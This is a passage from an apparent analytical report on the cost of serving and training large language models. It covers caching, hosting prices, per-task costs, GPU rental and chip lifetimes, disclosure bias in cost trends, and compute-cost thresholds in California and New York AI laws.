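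A cache also helps only if the request reaches the chips that hold it. In a test of MiniMax M3, one arrangement of chips read 29% of the text from its cache when 96% was theoretically possible, because sessions kept going to the wrong chips. It produced 40% fewer tokens than a simpler arrangement.

Because of caching, long prompts can be cheaper per token than short ones. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* reports that the earlier Kimi K2.6 cost $0.18 per million tokens on the B300 for ordinary chat requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Kimi K3 cost $0.10 per million on agent requests many times longer. The models differ, so caching may not explain the whole gap, but K3 is much larger than K2.6.

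The software used to serve a model improves quickly after the model's release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's output on the B200 rose by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks with no change to the hardware. On an AMD chip, where the model had barely worked on the first day, output rose more than a hundredfold in a month. A cost measured in a model's first week can therefore be far too high.

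None of these measurements include idle time, because the benchmark keeps the chips supplied with work. But a host has to own or rent enough servers for its busiest hour. If its average load is 40% of what its chips can handle, Kimi K3 costs it $0.26 per million tokens instead of $0.10.

### A day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek published figures for a real service, covering the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. V3 and R1 ran on an average of 226.75 servers. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the same price DeepSeek used to estimate V3's training cost, the day cost $87,072. The company also calculated what it would have earned if it had billed every token at R1's prices.

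| | Tokens | R1's price per million | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek gave the result as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit as a percentage of cost. As a percentage of revenue, which is how investors usually state a margin, it is 85%.

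The figures are consistent. At the reading and writing speeds DeepSeek gave, the day's input would keep about 95 servers busy and its output about 131, and the total almost exactly matches the reported average. Writing therefore accounted for 58% of the cost, although only 22% of the tokens were output. The average cost was $0.11 per million tokens, counting both input and output, or $0.52 per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output.

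DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave automatic discounts at night. It did not publish the actual figure. To take an invented example, if customers had paid for only a third of the tokens, at half of R1's price on average, revenue would have been about $94,000. That is 8% more than the cost of the servers, compared with the theoretical margin of 545%.

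The cost also depends on how servers are used when demand is low. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. Keeping all 278 for serving would have cost $106,752, or 23% more. A hosting company with no research of its own would have to pay for the quiet hours unless it found other work for the chips.

### Prices from competing hosts

Someone without chips can estimate the cost of serving an open-weight model from what hosting companies charge. Several companies may sell access to the same model, and customers can switch between them easily, so prices tend to fall towards the costs of the more efficient hosts. If the cheapest host of Heron charges $0.60 per million tokens and makes money, its cost must be below $0.60. That price is a rough ceiling on the efficient hosts' costs, but it doesn't limit what a slower rival charging $1.20 might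 spend.

The ceiling fails if the host sells at a loss to win customers. It can also mislead if the host runs a compressed version of the model or serves it very slowly. Some low prices are also temporary. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's April 2026 list price for its Pro model included a time-limited discount. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla lists as the first increase in an open model's list price. The old price may have been below cost, or DeepSeek may have found that customers would pay more. A benchmark like SemiAnalysis's can help distinguish these explanations because it does not depend on what anyone charges.

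### Why an API price is not a cost

When only the developer and its partners can run a model, outsiders cannot time it on their own chips, but they can time a similar open-weight model instead. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they believe the models have a similar number of parameters, though Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter counts of its models.

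Claude Fable 5.2's list prices are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the median agent request costs the customer about 18 cents, assuming that 95% of its input comes from the cache and that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, as it does at OpenAI. Serving the same request with Kimi K3, the stand-in for Fable, costs about 1.5 cents, so Fable's price is about 12 times that cost. Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15% of its revenue, which makes its average price about seven times its cost. The 12-fold ratio is therefore plausible, but it can't give Fable's serving cost.

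A model's size is a poor guide to what it costs to serve. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that Kimi K3 costs $0.11 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB200 system at 50 tokens a second for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* reports $0.009 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 75 tokens a second. V4 Pro has more than half as many parameters as K3 but costs less than a tenth as much to run, even at a higher speed. Some of the difference may come from software, since the tests of V4 Pro continued into October. An analyst who used the wrong model as a stand-in could still misestimate the cost by a factor of ten.

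The gap between a model's price and its serving cost includes more than the developer's profit. Suppose Heron's developer charges $5 per million tokens and spends $1 per million to serve them. A cloud company that resells Heron keeps a fifth of the price, so the developer receives $4. The developer also serves one million tokens to free users for every two million it sells, so each paid million has to cover $1.50 of serving costs. That leaves the developer $2.50. An outsider who sees only the $5 price cannot distinguish this developer from one that sells directly, has no free users and spends $2.50 per million tokens, because both make the same profit.

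Under a flat subscription, a customer pays the same amount however many tokens they use. If Heron's developer charges $20 a month, a customer who uses 2 million tokens pays $10 per million, while one who uses 50 million pays $0.40 per million and costs the developer $50 to serve. The average revenue per token depends on the mix of light and heavy users, which companies rarely publish.

Scarce capacity can also raise prices. If a developer has more demand than its chips can serve, it can charge more to reduce the queue, even though the chips cost the same as before. Anthropic has had such a shortage, and has also had to rent extra capacity at short notice at higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Its price per token could reflect the shortage, the more expensive chips or neither.

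Competition, by contrast, pushes prices down. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026). It listed them at $4 and $20 by September 9, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models. As with Fable 5.2's lower price, the cut need not mean that the model became cheaper to run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that reasoning models cost up to 83 times as much per token as ordinary models before the release of DeepSeek-R1, and about half as much as ordinary models within two quarters of it. Serving costs cannot plausibly have changed that much in six months, so much of the earlier premium was probably profit, although the models in the comparison also changed.

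Even a price difference that seems to follow cost is hard to interpret. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis suggests that fast modes may bring higher margins. But in its measurements of Kimi K3, generating tokens 2.5 times as fast multiplies the cost by 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the starting speed, so doubling the price could raise or lower Anthropic's margin.

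### From cost per token to cost per task

Two models with the same price per token can cost customers very different amounts for the same task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. When Artificial Analysis compared them in September 2026, they tied on its main index of ability, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

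One reason is hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model's customer usually does not see but pays for as output. In the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, these steps accounted for a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens. Customers can often set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of these settings only on tasks that a model solved at every setting, so extra effort could not improve the result. The highest setting still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

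Agents multiply the cost again because they reread their growing history at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the same set of software problems for an average of $0.27 each at low effort and $1.24 at very high effort. The average number of calls to the model rose from about 15 to 28, and spending on input more than tripled. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. Without it, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needed about four times as many calls as at low effort and cost more than four times as much.

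*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down spending on coding agents that use Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but only 27% to 38% of the spending. Output made up about 3% of the tokens and half of the spending, because Moonshot charges about 50 times as much for an output token as for a cached one. Shortening the answers can therefore save more than removing far more text from the history.

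Removing history can also make the work worse. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested four models on questions that require several documents. Deleting the models' earlier reasoning lowered the cost, but the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points. A cheap attempt that fails is expensive if someone has to repeat it, so a fair comparison divides by the success rate:

Cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

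PitchBook applies this formula to a task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. One attempt costs $1.20 with Claude Mythos 5 and $0.60 with Claude Opus 4.8. If Mythos succeeds 90% of the time and Opus 65%, a completed task costs $1.33 with Mythos and $0.92 with Opus, so the weaker model is still cheaper. PitchBook also considers a $17 cost of failure. Adding that cost for every failed attempt raises the totals to about $3.20 for Mythos and $10 for Opus, which makes Mythos cheaper. But the calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, and the measurements above show that token use varies greatly between models and settings.

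Moon counted the tokens actually used on 30 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer cost 2.5 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra, 7.7 cents with Claude Sonnet 5 at its default setting and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5. Fable solved all 30 problems and Terra solved 28. Costs also varied widely between calls to Sonnet. Half cost about 4 cents or less, but the most expensive cost 53 cents.

The range is even wider for longer work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which tested data-analysis agents, a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with Z.ai's GLM, about 150 times less. But all these figures use list prices, so they measure what a task costs the customer. To find what the task costs to serve, an analyst has to multiply the tokens used by the serving cost per token, which outsiders can measure only for open-weight models.

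### When someone else runs the model

Releasing the weights moves part of the serving cost to other companies. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly 20-fold within months. Over the same period, DeepSeek's own share of the tokens its models produced fell every month, so other hosts were paying a growing part of the cost of running them.

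This can distort comparisons between companies' accounts. In the earlier example, Heron cost $1 million a month to serve, and three-quarters of that moved to other hosts and users when its developer released the weights. Suppose the developer also spends $3 million a month on research computing. Serving then falls from 25% of its computing bill before the release to 8% afterwards. The company now looks much more focused on research than a rival that sells a similar model only through an API, even though the developer's research has not changed.

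The amounts involved are growing. Open-weight models had a 56% share of Vercel's tokens in August 2026, and they were eight of the ten most used models that month on OpenRouter, a similar service, according to Mozilla. Customers of these services are probably quicker to switch models than most, but large companies that do not use such services have also moved to open models. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on them and aims for 70% within a year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hungarian site Infostart.

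AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. If 40% of those go to open models at the $0.10 per million that SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, serving them costs about $1,800 a day, or $660,000 a year. Smaller models would cost less, and idle servers would raise the figure. The computing expense appears in AT&T's accounts if it runs the models on its own servers, or in a hosting company's accounts if it pays one to run them, and the models' developers may record none of it.

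## Comparing costs across years

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 using 30.8 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. H100 rental prices have since fallen and risen again, so the estimated cost of the run depends on the date of the price used.

| Date | Price per H100-hour | Type of price | Cost of Llama 3 405B's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Market index | $94 million |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Same market index | $73 million |
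| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | $52 million |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | $72 million |
| August 2026 | $3.38 | Median on-demand price | $104 million |
| October 2026 | $6.88 | Amazon's on-demand list price | $212 million |

The first two prices are from *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), which takes them from an index by Silicon Data. The contract prices are from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Akash Network, a cloud computing company, gives the August median for customers who rent by the hour without a commitment. The last price is from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026).

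The six prices come from more than one series. The index fell 23% between September 2024 and June 2025, and contract prices rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Each of these changes compares prices of the same kind, but the increase from $2.35 to $3.38 partly reflects the switch from one-year contracts to hourly rental.

SemiAnalysis points out that providers often change their posted prices only after the contract market has moved. A series built from price lists can therefore show a change months late.

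Prices from 2023 are harder to establish. Crosley reports a peak of $8 an hour in late 2024, but the index was already near $3 that September, so $8 can't have been a typical price by then. Some contracts give better evidence. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 were renewing H100 rentals at the same rate they had agreed in 2023 or 2024.

### Why old chips became more expensive

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, became available. Instead, demand from AI agents and open-weight models kept prices up, and then a memory shortage made new servers more expensive.

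In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre operators then delayed or cancelled purchases because they no longer expected enough profit. Fewer new chips reached the market, and by March customers could hardly find an H100 to rent for any length of time.

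AI chips also have their own high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that this memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%, so the increase looks real. If every component's cost is off in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%, which overlap.

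Higher prices explain only part of that increase. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as the H200. The 63% is a share of component cost, whereas the selling price also has to cover design and profit. A 10% rise in the price of memory would add about 6% to the cost of the components, and a smaller percentage to the price of the chip if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost.

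These shares stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the shortage. Akash Network cites a report by The Information that prices will rise further, with Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 costing about 17% more. That would add at least $5 billion to the hardware for a one-gigawatt data centre, raising Epoch AI's estimate for such a data centre from $38 billion to at least $43 billion.

But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The 14% difference between that figure and the $38 billion comes from the methods, not from a change in prices.

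### How long the chips last

For a developer that owns its chips, the cost of a run depends on how many years the chips will be useful. The table below gives the cost of Llama 3 405B's run for three service lives. It uses the formula for owned chips from the section on pricing, assuming constant use and electricity at 14 cents per chip-hour.

| Service life | At the price before the shortage ($31,250 per chip) | At a rough 2026 price ($43,750 per chip) |
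|---|---|---|
| Three years | $41 million | $56 million |
| Four years | $32 million | $43 million |
| Six years | $23 million | $30 million |

Both prices include the chip's share of the server and network. The 2026 price is inferred from Chinese prices. An H100 server cost about 3.4 million yuan in China in September 2026, or roughly $486,000. Chinese buyers were paying nearly twice the American price for servers with B300 chips. If the same ratio held for H100s, which it may well not, an H100 server would cost about $267,000 in the United States. That is 40% more than the $190,000 Patel and Nishball reported in 2025, so the table raises the whole cost per chip by 40%.

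The highest figure is about two and a half times the lowest. Going from a three-year to a six-year life lowers the cost by almost half, more than the assumed change in price does.

Recent evidence favours assuming longer chip lives. SemiAnalysis says that in 2025 financial analysts criticized cloud companies for assuming that chips would last six years. By early 2026 some customers were signing H100 contracts that run through 2028, at least five years after the first of these chips went into use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's first big equipment deal is a five-year lease, and that lenders provided about $35 billion based on the lease payments and the equipment's resale value.

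The shortage also makes the method that Cottier and colleagues used less reliable. Their method assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, so a three-year-old chip is worth 38% of its original price. If that chip still rents for as much as when it was new, the method makes a training run on old chips look much cheaper than it is.

Service life matters just as much for a whole data centre. Epoch AI converts the $38 billion into a yearly cost by calculating the annual payment that would repay it with interest over the life of the equipment, then adds operating costs. The total is $8.5 billion a year. It would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

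### Building a series

Analysts can compare the costs of models from different years in current dollars, in inflation-adjusted dollars, or by valuing computation at constant prices. In an invented example, Heron's developer trained one version in 2023 and another in 2026, and general inflation over the three years was 10%.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 times |
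| Cost in current dollars | $40 million | $600 million | 2.5 times |
| Cost in 2023 dollars | $40 million | $545 million | 2.4 times |
| Computation at 2023 prices | $40 million | $1,200 million | 3.1 times |

Current dollars measure what the developer has to raise, so they suit a forecaster who wants to know whether anyone can pay for the next model. They are also the right basis for comparing costs with company accounts. But they mix changes in quantity with changes in price. A developer that did a run in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026 would have paid 38% more the second time at contract prices, and that increase would appear as growth in a current-dollar series.

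Inflation-adjusted dollars measure the cost of training a model by what else the money could have bought. Because training costs are growing so quickly, adjusting for inflation makes little difference over three years, but it matters over a decade. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* and Epoch AI's later estimates use 2023 dollars, so a figure of $500 million would be a few per cent higher in today's money. The adjustment uses consumer prices, so it does not remove the effect of changes in chip prices.

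Computation at constant prices multiplies every model's FLOP by the same price, so it grows exactly as fast as the computation. This makes it the best of the three measures for forecasting a model's abilities, which depend on how much training it gets. In the example, it gives $1.2 billion for a run that cost $600 million, because the price of an operation had halved.

A FLOP count can also miss some of the improvement in newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6 times. Newer systems move data faster, which matters greatly for serving agents. An analyst who valued serving capacity by operations alone would miss almost half of the improvement.

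### The frontier and a fixed level of ability

The cost of training the best model of the day has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on the period. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for the largest models equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year.

Growth in computation gives a rough check on these rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that training computation for frontier language models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Dividing the growth in computation by 1.3 implies that costs grow by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 each year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI measures from 2020.

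At the same time, the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling, partly because chips are getting better. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found in August 2026 that AI chips' performance per dollar had grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, the chips needed for a fixed number of operations become a third cheaper every year. A run that used $40 million worth of new chips in 2023 would use about $12 million worth in 2026.

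Somala's figure is compatible with the rise in H100 rents because it reflects buyers moving to newer chips, while the rent is the price of one particular chip. A developer that still trains on H100s has not had the full benefit of the newer chips.

Better training methods reduce the cost further, because a new model can match an old one with fewer operations. Developers rarely retrain a model to repeat an old result, so analysts have to compare pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3, released eight months after Llama 3 70B, did much better on tests with about half the computation, so the computation needed to match the older model fell by at least half in that time. One pair can't establish a rate, though, and DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient.

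Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of ability. This lag measures how quickly a given level of ability becomes free to download, but not what it cost the open-weight developers to reach it.

The cost of using a given level of ability is also falling. Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 1.7 times as many tokens on the same chips after six weeks of software improvements.

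Lower unit costs have not reduced total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending rises. Frontier developers have used each gain in efficiency to train bigger models. A government that wants to match next year's best model should plan for rising costs, although matching last year's will get cheaper.

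### How release decisions bias a trend

Analysts can include only models whose costs are known or can be estimated, and developers decide which those are. Suppose four companies each train one model a year and spend the same amount in both years. In the second year, the two that sell access through an API stop publishing anything about training.

| Developer | Release mode | Cost of the run in each year | Documented in year one | Documented in year two |
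|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | API-based | $120 million | Yes | No |
| B | API-based | $80 million | Yes | No |
| C | Open-weight | $12 million | Yes | Yes |
| D | Open-weight | $8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Average of documented models | | | $55 million | $10 million |

The documented average falls by 82% although no company spent less. If all four companies had doubled their spending, it would still have fallen, from $55 million to $20 million.

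Missing estimates of training computation can distort the cost trend even when a study includes only the largest models. Cottier and colleagues selected models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released. If a costly model has no computation estimate, the next model takes its place on the list and lowers the trend.

A chart of the most expensive training run to date, such as Poleg's, can't fall, and it stays flat until a run sets a new record. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in July 2025, which is growth of about 3 times a year. If Grok 4 still held the record in July 2026, growth measured to that date would be only about 2.1 times a year. The slowdown might be real, or other developers might have trained more expensive models without documenting them. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier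 models after early 2025.

This can happen within one company. OpenAI sold GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 through its API and its own products and published no training computation for either. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model and disclosed the chip-hours used to train it, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, would have cost at least $172 million at the same price. An analyst who had costs only for GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b would conclude that OpenAI's training costs had fallen by about 90% in two and a half years, although the company tripled its data-centre capacity twice over roughly the same period.

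The bias is hard to notice because open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones. A database of documented models can look almost complete because it includes systems nearly as good as the best, yet still lack the most expensive training runs.

An analyst can reduce this error by following the same developers over time. In the invented example, C and D alone average $10 million in both years, which is the correct trend for those two companies but provides no information about A and B. For A and B, it is better to list the missing models and use each company's total computing bill as an upper limit on their cost than to average only the models that remain.

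### The billion-dollar run

In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation multiplies GPT-4's $40 million training cost by 2.4 for each year after March 2023. Over nearly four years, the cost grows by a factor of about 28, to $1.1 billion. The study's 90% range for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, gives a cost of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

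Costs have kept up with the projection so far. The trend implied about $310 million for July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month, is $500 million. If costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from that estimate, a run would have passed $1 billion in spring 2026.

No published estimate of the cost of a single run has reached $1 billion. The earlier rough calculation from Anthropic's accounts gives $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion for all the company's final runs in the third quarter of 2026, so a single $1 billion run is possible but unproven.

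Some developer has probably already spent $1 billion on a final training run. The cost trend implies it, and the companies that could afford it publish the least, so it could have happened without being reported. Their limited disclosure also means there isn't enough public evidence to settle the question.

The date when costs are projected to reach $1 billion also depends on how the chips are priced. The projection uses the cost of owning them. Cloud prices were about twice as high on average, so with costs growing 2.5 times a year, a projection based on cloud prices would reach $1 billion about nine months earlier.

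Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that developers would likely spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Public estimates are lower, although the top of the range for GPT-4.5, $792 million, comes close.

### Growth in company spending

Company accounts avoid some of the bias because their totals include unreleased and undocumented models. Epoch AI calculates that spending on computing has grown about 4 times a year at Anthropic and about 3 times a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about 5.5 times in 2024 and 3 times in 2025.

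These rates can't substitute for growth in the cost of a training run. If a company's computing bill quadrupled each year while the cost of its final runs grew 2.4-fold, the share of the bill spent on those runs would shrink by 40% a year, and a forecast that assumed a constant share would soon be far off.

Higher prices account for part of the increase too. If a computing bill quadruples while the average price of a chip-hour rises by a third, the company has bought only three times as many hours. By contrast, the growth in OpenAI's electrical capacity in 2024 and 2025 understated the growth in its computing power, because newer chips did more work for the same electricity. OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity each year, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year.

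Neither growth rate can last long. If it quadrupled every year, Anthropic's bill of about $40 billion a year would reach $640 billion by late 2028. The largest cloud companies are on course for about $770 billion in combined capital investment in 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

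### Why dollar thresholds in law drift

Changing prices also affect laws that use training cost to decide which models to regulate. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to reasonably assess that cost using average cloud prices when training began. The full text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

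When legislators wrote the bill, the cost test made little difference. On H100s at 35% utilization, 10²⁶ operations take about 80 million chip-hours. At the September 2024 price of $3.06 per chip-hour, they would have cost $245 million, so almost any model that met the compute test would also have met the cost test.

As chips improve, the cost test would begin to exempt models from the law even if they exceed the computation limit. If the price of computation fell as quickly as Somala's measure of performance per dollar has risen, 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million around the end of 2026, a little over two years after September 2024.

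The bill adjusted its dollar amounts each year from 2026 using California's consumer price index. That would have raised the threshold by a few per cent a year while computation became cheaper, so the adjustment would have exempted models even sooner than a fixed threshold.

Rents can also move against the trend, as they did in 2026. Suppose an efficient developer needed 50 million H100-hours for 10²⁶ operations, which implies utilization of about 57%. The run would have cost $85 million at the contract price of October 2025 and $118 million five months later, and the bill would have covered the model only at the later price.

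New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar test. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or $5 million for a model distilled from a frontier model. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, developers were to calculate this cost at the published market price of cloud computing. At Amazon's October 2026 list price, the 50-million-hour run would cost $344 million, almost three times its cost at the March contract price. A distilled model that needed as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, which is above the $5 million threshold, but $4.2 million at $1.50, which is below it.

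Neither state now has a cost test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the law that California passed instead of SB 1047. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

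New York repealed its original definitions in 2026 and adopted the same two thresholds, as the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website shows. SB 53 is in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Senate's copy of the code.

| Law | Computation | Cost of computing | Developer's revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million | None | Vetoed in 2024 |
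| RAISE Act, original (New York) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million | None | Repealed |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | Over 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The table leaves out the separate tests for fine-tuned and distilled models in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

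A revenue test is easier to check than a cost test, especially for a company that publishes accounts, and it does not depend on the price of a chip-hour. However, it does depend on how a model is released. A developer that gives away its weights may earn little from an expensive model, and would avoid the heaviest duties unless its affiliates had enough revenue. Meta and Alibaba could not avoid them this way, because revenue from their other businesses counts.

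The models covered by the limit of 10²⁶ operations will also change over time. More developers can afford that much computation each year, so the law will cover more models. But better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so some models as capable as those covered today will fall below the limit. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model or developer meets the definitions.
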